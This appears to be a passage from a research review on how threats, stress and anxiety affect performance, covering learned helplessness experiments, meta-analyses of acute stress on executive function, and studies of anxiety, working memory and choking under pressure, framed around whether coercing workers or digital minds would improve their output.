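In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2009) used money to test how extreme pressure affects people's performance. In rural India, they paid 87 participants to play six games that required memory, creativity or motor skill. Participants in the top group could win about half of what a villager typically spent in a year. They did worst, while the groups with small and medium prizes performed about equally well. In a second experiment, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pressed two keys in alternation or solved addition problems. A larger prize made them faster at pressing the keys but worse at addition.

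The second experiment found the pattern that Yerkes and Dodson claimed, but in people and with a task that requires some thought. Neither experiment punished participants for failing. They only missed out on a prize, which may be painful but is not the same as being hurt. The experiments are evidence that very high stakes impair performance, but they do not show whether a threat of the same importance would impair it more.

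They also create a problem for the claim that rewards are always the better motive for hard work. If pressure does the damage, an owner who replaced a terrible threat with a life-changing prize might gain nothing. Modest rewards would avoid this problem, and so might modest penalties. On this evidence, Caplan's life-or-death incentives look like a poor choice for hard work, whether offered as a reward or a threat.

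### Dogs that stopped trying

In all these experiments the animal could eventually make the shocks stop by learning which box or exit was right. Overmier and Seligman (1967) studied what happens when it can't. They strapped dogs into a harness and gave them a series of shocks that the dogs could not prevent or shorten. A day later they put each dog in a box divided by a low barrier. The lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor and continued until the dog jumped over the barrier. Dogs with no history of shock usually learn this quickly. Many of the dogs from the harness stopped trying to escape after a few trials and took the shock.

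Overmier and Seligman tested whether the dogs had learned to hold still in the harness, or to make some movement that later got in the way of jumping. They paralysed some dogs with the drug curare during the first set of shocks, so that the dogs could not practise any movement. These dogs also failed to escape the next day.

The pain of the shocks could still have caused the later failure to escape. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, separated pain from lack of control by comparing three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the first group could end each shock in the harness by pressing a panel with their heads. A second group was yoked to the first, so it received shocks of the same number, strength and length, but pressing the panels had no effect. The third group got no shocks in the harness. *Neurocognitive effects of stress* calls this a triadic design. The first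 two groups should later fail equally often if pain alone causes the failure, but only the yoked dogs should fail if lack of control causes it.

In the box with the barrier, six of the eight yoked dogs failed to escape on at least nine of their ten trials. None of the dogs that had controlled their shocks failed that often, and only one of the unshocked dogs did. Seligman and Maier called the effect learned helplessness, because they thought the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did affected the shocks. Seligman later estimated that about two thirds of some 150 dogs given inescapable shocks became helpless, and the rest escaped normally. About one in twenty dogs that had never been given inescapable shocks also failed to escape.

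Dogs that had first learned to escape shocks in the box did not become helpless after inescapable shocks in the harness, so having had control seemed to protect them. Overmier and Seligman found that helplessness wore off within about two days of a single session. Dogs that went through several sessions were slower to recover.

Unlike the mouse experiment, these experiments measured initiative. Jumping a barrier is a simple task that an ordinary dog learns in a few trials. If fear harmed only complex thinking, the yoked dogs should have learned it too. They failed because they lacked initiative, which matters as much in simple work as in complex work, where someone has to begin the search for a solution.

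### Passivity as the default

Maier and Seligman (2016) reversed their own theory in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*. They now argue that passivity is the normal, unlearned response to prolonged harm, and that an animal instead learns, when it can, that it has control.

The evidence came mainly from rats. Long-lasting shock activates the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of brainstem cells that releases serotonin in other parts of the brain. This increases fear and inhibits escape. If the animal can stop the shock, circuits in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, detect this and reduce the activity of the raphe cells. In one set of experiments, rats could turn a wheel to stop shocks to the tail. When researchers silenced part of the prefrontal cortex, the rats still stopped the shocks, but later behaved as helplessly as rats that had no control. When researchers activated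 the same region during inescapable shocks, the rats later escaped normally.

On the old theory, the helpless dogs in these experiments had learned that nothing they did would stop the shock, which was no longer true in the new box. On the new theory, the yoked dogs had not learned this, but the dogs with working panels had learned that they had control, and this protected them. A worker under prolonged punishment would then become passive unless it had good evidence that its own actions could end the punishment. Results from the rats with a silenced prefrontal cortex suggest that even successful action does not prevent passivity if the brain fails to register the success as control.

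Control over shock does not protect every animal. When Baratta and colleagues (2018) repeated the wheel experiment with female rats, the females learned to stop the shocks but later did no better than females that had no control. Most earlier research used males, so the protective effect of control may be less general than the theory suggests.

### Unsolvable problems in people

Researchers can't give people severe shocks, so they have used loud noise and unsolvable problems instead. Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, gave some students noise they could not turn off and others puzzles with no solution. Both groups later did worse at solving anagrams than students given noise they could stop or puzzles they could solve. The effect carried over from one kind of task to another, which suggests it was not just a bad habit learned in the first task.

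In experiments that David Glass and Jerome Singer ran around 1970, people did simple mental tasks during unpredictable bursts of loud noise. They adapted to the noise and performed reasonably well while it lasted. Afterwards, in quiet, they gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles and missed more errors when proofreading. People who had been told they could press a button to stop the noise did better afterwards, although most never pressed it. Measuring output only while a threat is present could therefore miss much of the harm.

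Frankel and Snyder (1978) suggested a rival explanation for the human results, that people who have just failed stop trying so that a second failure will not make them look stupid. They gave students unsolvable problems and then anagrams, which they described to some students as very difficult and to others as moderately difficult. Those told "very difficult" did better, presumably because failure would be less embarrassing. Helplessness theory predicts the opposite, since expecting a harder task should further discourage someone who already feels unable to succeed. Roth and Kubal (1975) found that a small amount of failure could even improve later performance, while a larger amount harmed it. Performance does drop after failure, but in people this may be partly because they protect their pride by trying less, rather than because their thinking is impaired.

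### Control over punishment

The mice in the 1908 experiment had complete control over the shocks, because they could avoid them all by learning to tell the boxes apart. Nearly all of them learned, however strong the shock. Severe but controllable punishment may slow learning on a hard task, but it does not seem to stop it. The yoked dogs had no control, and most of them stopped trying even on an easy task. For an owner, punishment that workers can't control looks like the worse mistake, because it loses their effort as well as their care.

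A punishment that depends on results can still be out of the worker's control. Suppose an owner demands a correct solution by noon, and the best worker using the best method finds one only half the time. That worker gets punished on half of all days for reasons it can't control. Caplan's threat to punish every copy that falls short of a record has this problem wherever luck affects the result. The mistaken punishments in Dari-Mattiacci's model have it too.

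Workers therefore tend to have less control over the outcome when a task is harder. On easy tasks, effort reliably brings success, so a worker can soon learn that it is safe as long as it does the job. On hard tasks, good decisions often fail and bad ones sometimes succeed. The owner could give the worker back some control by punishing careless methods instead of bad results, but would then have to know which methods were careless. In research, even experts disagree about which approach is sensible.

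## Laboratory experiments on acute stress and threat

Researchers can give people much harder problems than they can give mice, but they can't frighten people nearly as much. In a typical experiment on acute stress, researchers randomly assign volunteers to a stressful experience or a bland version of it, then give everyone the same mental test. If the stressed group does worse, stress is probably the reason.

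### How researchers induce stress

The Trier Social Stress Test causes stress mainly through embarrassment. In the version described in *Smelling the romantic partner’s natural body odor*, volunteers have ten minutes to prepare a speech for a mock job interview. They speak for five minutes and then do difficult arithmetic for another five, in front of a camera and two judges in white coats. The judges keep a neutral expression and give no feedback, so the volunteers can't tell how they are doing.

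In the cold pressor test, volunteers hold a hand in ice-cold water for up to a few minutes, while a control group uses warm water. Xin, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Exposure to the Cold Pressor Stress Impairs Working Memory Functions*, tested 24 people with both cold and warm water at different times. The cold water raised their blood pressure and cortisol and impaired their working memory. Other researchers add an observer or a camera, so that volunteers are watched while they are in pain.

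In threat-of-shock experiments, the experimenter attaches electrodes to the volunteer and explains that a shock may come at any moment during some parts of the task but never during others. The experimenter delivers few shocks. Uncertainty seems to make a threat more powerful. In *Uncertain Drop vs. Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor*, an uncertain threat produced stronger bodily responses than exposure to cold water while someone watched.

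These methods also differ in when they measure thinking. Threat-of-shock experiments measure it while people are afraid. *Development and validation of the socio-evaluative N-back task* points out that researchers using the Trier test measure working memory only after the stressful part is over. A worker under threat would have to work both during the stress and after it.

### The 2016 meta-analysis

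Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016) combined 51 studies with 2,486 participants in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, a meta-analysis, which averages results across studies. They divided inhibition into cognitive inhibition, the ability to ignore distracting information, and response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action. The table gives their averages, with negative values where stress made performance worse. Some studies measured more than one ability.

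| Ability | Studies | Effect of stress ($g$) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 34 | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 |
| Cognitive flexibility | 6 | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 |
| Cognitive inhibition | 16 | −0.21 | −0.38 to −0.04 |
| Response inhibition | 6 | +0.30 | +0.02 to +0.57 |

The effect on working memory is small. If scores are normally distributed, the average stressed person does better than about 42 percent of calm people. The estimate for cognitive flexibility is larger but much less certain, because it comes from only six studies with 280 participants. Shields and colleagues calculated that a single experiment would need 330 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. So the evidence is weakest for flexibility, the ability that matters most to the claim that fear would ruin complex digital work.

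Shields and colleagues suggested that stress weakens people's control over their thoughts but strengthens control over their movements, which would help someone who has to fight or run. They acknowledged another possible explanation, that stressed volunteers get annoyed with the experimenter and stop trying. But annoyance wouldn't easily explain better response inhibition, if stress really does improve it.

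### Memory load, severity and cortisol

The average effect of stress on working memory combines very different results from easy and hard tests. The effect was −0.30 on tests that demanded a lot of memory and −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, on less demanding ones. This supports the idea that stress mainly harms difficult thinking.

Harsher stress also impaired working memory more. Shields and colleagues rated the severity of each stressor from 0 to 4. Stressful videos were rated 0, cold water 1, the Trier test 3, and experiences like ninety minutes of induced hypothermia or an hour as a mock prisoner of war 4. For each one-point increase in severity, the effect on working memory was worse by about 0.13. The studies differed in other ways too, so severity may not explain all of this difference.

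Better-controlled studies, such as those that excluded smokers and people on medication, found more harm to working memory. For the best-controlled studies with demanding tests, Shields and colleagues estimated an effect of −0.52. However, studies with more severe stressors also scored higher for control, so harsher treatment may explain part of the greater harm.

The effect was larger in studies with more men. Shields and colleagues suspected that this was because the best-controlled studies tended to recruit only men, and the apparent sex difference disappeared when they allowed for this. *Working memory is differentially affected by stress in men and women* (Schoofs, Pabst and colleagues, 2013) had reported the opposite sex difference in two experiments: stress made men respond faster on a working memory test and impaired women's performance.

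Working memory got worse as time passed after the stress began. Similarly, volunteers in Glass and Singer's noise experiments did worse after the noise had stopped. Geißler, Friehs and Domes reviewed the laboratory studies and proposed two periods of impairment, one in the first ten minutes after stress, when noradrenaline is high, and another from about 25 minutes, when cortisol takes effect.

Cortisol can't explain all of the effects of acute stress on cognition. Shields and colleagues compared their results with those from studies in which volunteers took cortisol as a drug. The drug impaired working memory at first but improved it after about an hour, whereas the impairment from stress kept growing. The drug had practically no effect on cognitive flexibility or on people's ability to ignore distractions, even though a fairly low dose of 10 milligrams raises cortisol four or five times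 as much as laboratory stress does. In *Physical Activity versus Psychological Stress*, stress and vigorous exercise raised cortisol by similar amounts, and neither changed working memory.

### The dispute over inhibition

Roos and colleagues objected that the meta-analysis had combined tests and stressors that were too different. It counted the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word, as a test of response inhibition, although the task arguably tests whether people can ignore the word. Some studies did not show that their volunteers' cortisol had risen. The study that found the largest benefit for response inhibition had stressed people only with difficult timed tests on which they could compare their results with other people's.

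Shields and Yonelinas replied in *Balancing precision with inclusivity in meta-analyses* by repeating the analysis without the disputed studies. Without the study that used timed tests, the benefit for response inhibition fell from 0.30 to 0.20. Without any Stroop studies, it fell to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant, though only four studies remained. Studies that had confirmed a rise in cortisol gave about the same results as the others. Shields and Yonelinas argued that different tests of inhibition draw partly on one underlying ability, so an average can show the effect of stress on that ability without predicting the result of any particular test. But they admitted that they couldn't explain why two experiments had found opposite effects of stress on the same test.

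Dang (2017), in a commentary on the meta-analysis, made the more damaging criticism that Shields and colleagues had misclassified a test in which people press a key for every digit except one. They had counted it as a test of cognitive inhibition, although it requires people to hold back a response. When Dang moved four studies that used this test into the response inhibition category, the benefit for that category shrank to 0.06, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.29. Shields (2017) defended the original classification with evidence that mistakes on this test come mostly from lapses of attention, but agreed that the effect of stress on inhibition was still unsettled.

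Neither exchange overturned the results for working memory and flexibility. However, Dang noted that stress had almost no effect (−0.06) in five studies that asked people to repeat a sequence in the order they heard it, a task Shields and colleagues had counted as a test of attention. Dang concluded that stress may impair people's ability to manipulate information but not their ability to store it. That would be a bigger problem for a programmer tracking how a variable changes than for someone copying figures from one form to another.

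### Newer experiments and null results

Weckesser, Grosskopf and colleagues (2026), in *Testing three models of cognitive stress effects*, ran a much larger, preregistered experiment with 303 healthy men. In the stress session, the men alternated between holding a hand in ice water and counting backwards from 2043 in steps of 17, while a screen showed them their own faces. In the control session, they used warm water and counted backwards from 25.

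Stress made the men worse at stopping an action they had already begun to prepare, especially 40 to 80 minutes after the stress. It didn't affect how well they switched between tasks or picked out images in a rapid sequence. When they did two tasks at once, stress slowed the decline in their efficiency over the session but made them worse at prioritizing the right task.

This is nearly the reverse of the 2016 pattern, in which stress improved response inhibition and impaired flexibility. It is a good reason to doubt the benefit for response inhibition. It also weakens the evidence that stress impairs flexibility, since Weckesser and colleagues planned their experiment to detect effects of about the size found in 2016. But they aimed for at least an 80 percent chance of detecting such an effect, so a single null result doesn't rule it out.

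Other recent results also differ from the 2016 averages. Geissler, Frings and Domes (2025), in *The effects of stress on working-memory-related prefrontal processing*, found that stress raised cortisol but didn't change working memory. *The effect of acute stress on executive function in children* (2026) reports an experiment on 181 children aged 9 to 11, divided among three groups. Stress raised cortisol but had no significant overall effect on executive functions. In *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching*, stress briefly made it easier to switch between two kinds of eye movement.

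Most of these results are compatible with a small average harm. Shields and colleagues calculated that an experiment needs nearly 700 people to detect an effect of −0.21 reliably, so a null result from a much smaller experiment is only weak evidence that stress has no effect. Small samples are a less convincing explanation for the results in older adults. In a meta-analysis, *Does older adults' cognition particularly suffer from stress*, stress had no clear effect on their executive functions (0.07) and, if anything, slightly improved their working memory (0.16, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.33). Nearly all the studies in the 2016 meta-analysis had tested groups with an average age between 18 and 29. Health may also matter, since Scott and Dickson (2025) reviewed 17 studies and found that stress was more likely to impair working memory in people with symptoms of depression.

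### Threat of shock and working memory

Studies using threat of shock complicate the rule that stress impairs performance more when a task demands more of memory. In 2006 Alexander Shackman and colleagues tested volunteers' working memory for either letters or positions on a screen. Under threat of shock, volunteers became less accurate at remembering positions but not letters. Volunteers with stronger bodily signs of anxiety were more impaired.

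In experiments published in 2012 and 2013, Katherine Vytal, Christian Grillon and colleagues then varied the difficulty of the memory task by asking volunteers whether each item matched the one that had appeared one, two or three places earlier. They measured fear by how hard the volunteers blinked at sudden bursts of noise, since frightened people blink harder. Threat impaired memory for letters on the easier versions but did little harm on the hardest one. In the 2012 experiment, people also showed less fear as the task got harder, possibly because concentrating on it left less attention for worrying about the shock. Threat impaired memory for positions at every level of difficulty, perhaps because looking out for danger uses the same kind of attention.

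Shields and colleagues found the opposite for verbal memory. Timing may explain the difference. Someone who expects a shock during a hard test can forget about it by concentrating, but someone who has just humiliated themselves in front of two judges still has high stress hormones when the test begins. People may also have made so many mistakes on the hardest version that threat could add few more.

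If hard work can displace fear, the case against using threats is weaker for work that needs constant concentration. But the volunteers could safely forget about the shock, because nothing they did would affect whether it came. Someone who would be punished for a wrong answer has a reason to think about the punishment each time they doubt their work. Most complex jobs also include many simple steps, and Vytal and colleagues found that threat harmed verbal memory most when the task was simple.

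### The narrowing of attention

Easterbrook's 1959 proposal that emotion makes people use fewer cues came from experiments in which volunteers did a main task while watching for signals elsewhere. Aroused volunteers tended to miss more of those signals but did the main task as well as before or better. If this narrowing removes distractions first and useful information later, performance should follow an inverted U as arousal rises, peaking at lower arousal for tasks that require more cues.

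In 1971 Weltman, Smith and Egstrom told inexperienced volunteers in a pressure chamber that it was simulating a dive to 60 feet, although the pressure never changed. These volunteers noticed fewer lights at the edge of their vision than people outside the chamber, but did about as well on a task in the centre.

Chajut and Algom (2003) tested whether stress improves performance on what a person is attending to. They stressed volunteers with difficult timed tests and then gave them the Stroop task. If stress simply uses up mental resources, people should find it harder to resist reading the word, because reading is automatic. If stress narrows attention to what the task requires, the word should interfere less with naming its colour. The word did interfere less, with an effect size of 0.61 in Dang's table. Roos and colleagues thought this study had not really stressed anyone in the usual sense,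 so the benefit may depend on the stress being mild.

Franziska Plessow and colleagues (2011) found that after the Trier test, volunteers were better at protecting their current task from distraction but worse at adjusting when circumstances changed. The pattern became stronger as more time passed after the test.

The wider evidence is less favourable to Easterbrook's theory. In the 2016 meta-analysis, stress made people somewhat worse at ignoring distractions on average. Weckesser and colleagues used the theory to predict that stress would make the men better at stopping an action, switching tasks and recognising images, and worse at handling two tasks at once. Stress instead made them worse at stopping and had no effect on switching or recognition. The results for handling two tasks at once partly fit the theory.

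Under a rival account, stress directs attention to whatever is most noticeable or threatening, whether or not it is relevant to the task. This may explain why some stressed people become more distractible. They concentrate on the task when it is the most important thing in view, but watch for anything else that might hurt them. A threat might then help someone find a single obvious error, but hinder them when the useful clue is somewhere they haven't thought to look.

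### From goals to habits

Stress can also change how people choose. A goal-directed choice depends on what the action leads to and how much the person wants that result now. A habit is a response that a situation triggers because that response worked there before. Habits are fast and need little working memory, but they fail when the goal changes.

Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf tested the effect of stress on this balance in 2009.

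1. Some volunteers held a hand in ice water while an experimenter watched and filmed them. Others used warm water.
2. All of them learned to choose symbols on a screen. One choice usually produced chocolate milk, and another usually produced orange juice.
3. They then ate either chocolate pudding or oranges until they wanted no more, which made one of the two drinks unappealing.
4. Finally, they chose between the symbols again, but received no more of either drink. They couldn't learn from a fresh disappointment, so they had to rely on what they already knew about each choice.

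Volunteers from the warm-water group chose the symbol for the unwanted drink less often, while the stressed volunteers kept choosing it. The stressed volunteers also knew less about which symbol led to which drink, so they may have failed to learn the connection. However, Schwabe and Wolf got a similar result in 2010 when they stressed people who had already learned it, which suggests that stress can also prevent people from using what they know.

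Ross Otto and colleagues (2013) used a two-stage task to distinguish planning from habit. Each first choice usually led to one set of options but occasionally led to the other. After winning money through the less likely route, a person acting from habit would repeat the first choice because it had been followed by a reward, while a person who planned would switch because the other first choice was more likely to lead back to the options that had paid. People who had a stronger bodily response to cold water planned less, but their reliance on habit did not change. The effect was greater in people with less working memory capacity, so having more capacity may partly protect planning.

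These experiments resemble real work more closely than most tests of executive functions do. A programmer who keeps applying the usual fix after the client has changed the requirements is making the same mistake as the volunteers who kept choosing the drink they no longer wanted. But when the goal stays the same, relying on habit does no harm and may save time.

Stress doesn't seem to make people short-sighted in general. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* combined 11 studies and found that stress had no consistent effect on whether people prefer a smaller sum now to a larger one later. According to *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States*, another meta-analysis found that stress affected risky decisions only when it was a bad strategy to seek rewards and take risks.

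### Noradrenaline, dopamine and the prefrontal cortex

The neuroscientist Amy Arnsten has proposed a mechanism that could explain many of these effects. For a person to keep something in mind after it disappears from view, cells in the prefrontal cortex have to keep exciting one another. When the person is alert but calm, moderate amounts of noradrenaline bind to sensitive receptors on these cells, called alpha-2A receptors. This closes nearby channels in the cell membrane, so signals from other cells have more effect.

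Under stress, noradrenaline rises enough to also bind to less sensitive receptors, and high levels of dopamine strongly stimulate D1 receptors. Chemical reactions inside the cells then open potassium channels, which weaken the incoming signals. The cells stop sustaining one another's activity and lose the information they were holding. The same chemicals strengthen the amygdala, which helps detect threats, and brain regions that control habits. In Arnsten's view, this shifts control from slow, deliberate thinking to fast reactions.

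The mechanism predicts an inverted U because too little noradrenaline or dopamine also weakens the network. *Effect of acute stress on working memory in pilots* summarises experiments on dopamine in other primates by Arnsten and Patricia Goldman-Rakic, who concluded that the prefrontal cortex works best within a narrow range of conditions. These findings give this inverted U a firmer basis than the curve psychologists attributed to Yerkes and Dodson, at least for tasks that depend on working memory.

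Most of the direct evidence comes from monkeys and rodents, and tests in people have had mixed results. In 2011 Schwabe, Wolf and colleagues gave volunteers propranolol, which blocks some noradrenaline receptors. Those who took it before the cold-water test did not shift towards habit. But Weckesser and colleagues gave some of their men atomoxetine, which keeps noradrenaline active for longer, and this did not change the effects of stress. Atomoxetine is a treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, so a single dose may not raise noradrenaline enough to do harm. Geissler and colleagues found slightly weaker prefrontal activity in stressed people during a demanding memory test, but the difference was marginally significant and their performance didn't suffer.

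### From mild stress to severe coercion

All these stressors are far milder than what the worst owner of a digital mind might do. Volunteers know that nobody will seriously injure them, that they can leave, and that they will be home in a few hours. By contrast, the definitions of battlefield stress collected in *Defining Acute Stress Reactions to support large scale combat operations* (2026) start from actual threats to life or horrific events.

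The trend with severity suggests that worse treatment would do more harm. Shields, Rivers and Ramey (2019) note that if stress has an inverted-U effect, mild stress may fall at or near the peak, so ordinary experiments could miss most of the damage. Dang's table includes two of the harsher studies in the 2016 meta-analysis. In one, the effect on repeating a sequence was −0.70 in special forces candidates during a gruelling exercise, though the interval just included zero. In the other, the effect on reaction time and attention was −0.91 in people exposed to cold. Exhaustion and numb fingers, rather than fear, might account for much of this.

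Severe stress doesn't always have this result. In *Assessment of Changes in Executive Functions and Attention of Cadets*, military cadets did better on one test after parachute jumps. They may have improved because they had taken it before, and people who choose a military career may cope unusually well with danger. The test also measured fairly basic skills, such as working through items in order.

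Extrapolating from the severity scale could overestimate or underestimate the effect on performance. The scale stops at about an hour of simulated captivity, so it can't be used to predict whether a mind under threat for months would adapt or break down. It also leaves out the incentive that a conditional threat would add, and trying harder to avoid pain might offset a loss of 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations.

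## Studies of anxiety, worry and working memory

Anxious people live with fear for much longer than volunteers in stress experiments, so they more closely resemble a worker under permanent threat. Psychologists distinguish state anxiety, how anxious someone feels at the moment, from trait anxiety, a lasting tendency to feel anxious. In a typical study, researchers measure trait anxiety with a questionnaire and compare how people with high and low scores perform on a mental task. Most of these people are healthy, and the task usually involves no threat worse than a poor score.

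### Worry and extra effort

Anxious people often do as well as calm people on mental tests, which is surprising if fear impairs thinking. In 1992 Michael Eysenck and Manuel Calvo proposed an explanation called processing efficiency theory, which *Anxiety and Cognitive Performance* (Eysenck, Derakshan and colleagues, 2007) later restated and extended. According to the theory, worry about failure takes up working memory that the task needs. But anxiety is unpleasant, so people who want to get rid of it try harder or find ways around the problem. The quality of their work holds up if they have effort to spare and falls if they don't.

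The theory depends on distinguishing effectiveness from efficiency. Effectiveness is the quality of performance, usually measured by accuracy. Efficiency is effectiveness relative to the effort or time spent. Suppose two proofreaders each find 18 of the 20 errors in a document, but the calm one takes 40 minutes and the anxious one takes 50. They are equally effective, but the anxious one finds 0.36 errors a minute while the calm one finds 0.45, so the anxious one is 20 percent less efficient.

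Eysenck and colleagues list many studies in which anxious people were as accurate as calm people but slower at reasoning, understanding a text or remembering digits. Calvo's reading experiments showed how some people compensate. Anxious readers who knew that someone was assessing them looked back at earlier parts of the text more often. When the researchers prevented this by presenting the text at a fixed pace, anxious readers repeated more of the words aloud or under their breath. They understood the text as well as calm readers did if they could use at least one of these strategies.

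Compensating for anxiety seems to leave people with less spare capacity. In some experiments, people did a main task while responding as fast as they could to occasional sounds or lights. Anxious people often did the main task as well as calm people but responded to the signals more slowly. In two studies from 1985, money for good results improved the performance of calm people but generally not of anxious people, perhaps because they were already trying about as hard as they could. If so, an owner who kept workers afraid would gain less from further incentives.

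The evidence about effort is mixed. Anxious people say they try harder, but heart and circulation measurements during a task usually show no extra effort. They aren't always slower either, according to *Worry is associated with inefficient functional activity and connectivity*, a brain-imaging study. *Trait Anxiety, Emotion Regulation, and Metacognitive Beliefs* reports that supporters of the theory have since decided that a single overall measure of efficiency is too simple.

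### Control of attention

Eysenck and colleagues' 2007 version, attentional control theory, predicts more specifically which abilities anxiety impairs. People can direct their attention according to their goals, or something conspicuous can capture it. Anxiety weakens goal-directed attention and strengthens the pull of conspicuous things, including the person's own worries. The theory therefore predicts that anxiety mainly harms inhibition and cognitive flexibility (called "shifting") and does less harm to keeping working memory up to date.

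Eysenck's rationale is that someone who senses danger without knowing where it is would be unwise to concentrate too hard on one thing. This is nearly the opposite of Easterbrook's proposal that emotion narrows attention. A frightened proofreader should be less likely to notice footsteps in the corridor if Easterbrook is right, and more likely if Eysenck is.

Researchers often test the theory with the antisaccade task, in which people have to look away from something that suddenly appears. In *Inhibitory attentional control in anxiety*, Basanovic, Notebaert and colleagues (2018) analysed results from 23 students with high trait anxiety and 20 with low trait anxiety. Each student looked at the centre of a screen until a face appeared on one side. In some blocks of trials they had to look at the face, and in others away from it. Looking at a sudden object is almost automatic, so looking away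 requires inhibition and takes longer. The extra time is called the antisaccade cost.

The delay was 104.5 milliseconds for the anxious students and 76.3 for the calm ones. When they had to look away, students looked the wrong way on about 15 percent of trials, with no reliable difference between the groups. The anxious students were therefore less efficient but no less accurate, as the theory predicts. *Anxiety, Inhibition, Efficiency, and Effectiveness* had reported the same pattern in two earlier experiments, with a larger delay when the cue was threatening. In another study, people waited for a tone before looking away, so they did not have to move their eyes while resisting a sudden cue. Anxious people were no slower than calm people in that study.

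Comparing how much longer each group took to look away from a face than to look at one overstates how much anxiety slowed the students down. Basanovic and colleagues' figures imply that anxious students took about 266 milliseconds to look away and calm students about 248, a difference of 7 percent. The rest of the difference between the groups arose because the anxious students were about 10 milliseconds faster to look at a face. That fits the idea that conspicuous things attract them more, but it would be an advantage in a job that involved spotting such things.

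The theory also predicts that anxious people will fall further behind others as a task gets harder, because they run out of ways to compensate. Basanovic and colleagues tested this by asking students to remember either six different digits or one digit repeated six times while they did the eye-movement task. The harder memory task didn't widen the gap between the more and less anxious students, and it slightly reduced the antisaccade cost for everyone. The memory task may have been too easy to overload anyone, or it may have used different mental resources from the eye-movement task.

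Other tasks support the prediction better. In two studies that Eysenck and colleagues describe, people moved each letter in a series forward through the alphabet, so that "BH" plus four became "FL". They had to remember the letters they had finished while working on the next. Anxious people's performance suffered most when the series had four letters and the moves were long.

### Anxiety and working memory capacity

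In 2016 Tim Moran published a meta-analysis of 177 samples, with 22,061 people, that compared anxiety with performance on tests of working memory capacity. More anxious people did worse, with an average effect size of $g = -0.334$. If scores are normally distributed, an average anxious person does better than about 37 percent of less anxious people. The effect is larger than the −0.20 that Shields and colleagues found for acute stress, but they combined experiments, while Moran used correlations.

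Lukasik, Waris and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Relationship of Anxiety and Stress With Working Memory Performance* that the result held for state and trait anxiety, for patients and healthy people, and for several kinds of memory test. But many of the studies used only one test, so they couldn't distinguish a weakness in working memory from a problem with that test. Lukasik and colleagues gave ten tests to 503 American adults online. The correlations between state anxiety and three combined memory scores ranged from −0.06 to −0.13. Moran's average corresponds to a correlation of about −0.16, so the online results were weaker but not very different. Lukasik and colleagues had also excluded people with moderate or severe depression, who may have included many of the most anxious.

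Anxiety isn't always associated with a smaller working memory capacity. *High Visual Working Memory Capacity in Trait Social Anxiety* (Moriya and Sugiura, 2012) found that people with more social anxiety could hold more visual information in mind, possibly because they spread their attention widely to look out for danger. The advantage disappeared when they had to ignore distractions.

Moran's correlation can't show that anxiety caused the poorer memory. *Associations between anxiety and working memory components in clinically evaluated children* describes three proposals: that anxiety impairs working memory, that poor working memory makes people prone to anxiety, and that each makes the other worse. Someone who often loses track of instructions has good reason to worry about the next set. Poor sleep or illness could also cause both problems. If poor memory caused all the anxiety, frightening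 a worker would not harm its memory.

Researchers can test the direction of causation by making people anxious, but the results depend on the method. *The impact of anxiety upon cognition*, a review, reports that threat of shock doesn't reduce the number of digits people can repeat, whereas cold water and threatening pictures do reduce working memory capacity. Brief fear therefore seems to cause some impairment, but these experiments can't show how much of Moran's figure is due to lasting anxiety.

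### Mathematics under pressure

Mathematics is useful for studying anxiety because many people fear it and researchers can easily vary how much working memory a problem needs. In 2001, Mark Ashcraft and Elizabeth Kirk asked people to do addition while remembering either two or six letters. People with mathematics anxiety did worse than others only when they had to remember six letters.

Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr studied choking under pressure, which means doing worse than usual because the result matters. Their paper *When High-Powered People Fail* (2005) reports that pressure harmed only people with high working memory capacity, and only on the problems that demanded the most working memory. Isegoria's blog post *Smart People Choke Under Pressure*, which quotes a news report, describes the procedure. Students took a 24-problem test without pressure. Before taking it again, they heard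 that a better score would earn their team a cash reward and that mathematics professors were evaluating them. The high-capacity group did much better than the low-capacity group on the first test but fell to its level on the second, while the low-capacity group's scores didn't change. Beilock told Live Science that pressure causes verbal worries, which take up working memory.

Unlike in most threat-of-shock experiments, the consequences here depended on performance, so the scores reflect the net effect of the incentive and the impairment. That effect was negative for able students on hard problems. But the experiment combined a reward with embarrassment and the risk of letting down a team, so it can't show which of these caused the harm.

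Beilock and DeCaro (2007) found that the harm from pressure came partly from a change of method. Without pressure, people with high working memory capacity tended to work through difficult problems step by step, while people with low capacity took shortcuts. Under pressure, the high-capacity group took shortcuts too, and became less accurate. When Beilock and DeCaro used problems on which a simple method worked best, the high-capacity group did well under pressure, because pressure stopped them from making the problems needlessly complicated. A frightened worker might likewise do better at a job where the obvious approach works best.

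Other researchers have replicated the main result. *Choking under pressure and working memory capacity* reports it on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The magazine *The Psychologist* describes a later experiment in which pressure again impaired mathematical performance in people with high capacity, but only in those who also had poor control of their attention. So high capacity alone may not make someone vulnerable to pressure.

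Owens and colleagues (2014) found nearly the reverse for test anxiety, which did the most harm to students with low working memory capacity. The results may be compatible, since Beilock and Carr put people under sudden pressure while Owens and colleagues compared people who differed in how anxious they were. People with more capacity may be able to cope with familiar worries, yet still abandon their best method when the stakes suddenly rise. This explanation is only a guess, so it is hard to predict which workers would suffer most from a permanent threat.

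### Whether anxious students know less

Students with more test anxiety get lower marks, with average correlations between −0.20 and −0.30. Kaminske's *The Relationship Between Test Anxiety and Exam Performance* describes the usual explanation, the interference hypothesis: worry uses up working memory during the exam, so students can't show what they know. The rival deficit account is that anxious students know less to begin with, perhaps because they study less effectively, so they have reason to be anxious and would do badly even if calm. In some studies, anxious students also did worse on take-home exams and ungraded quizzes, where there was less pressure.

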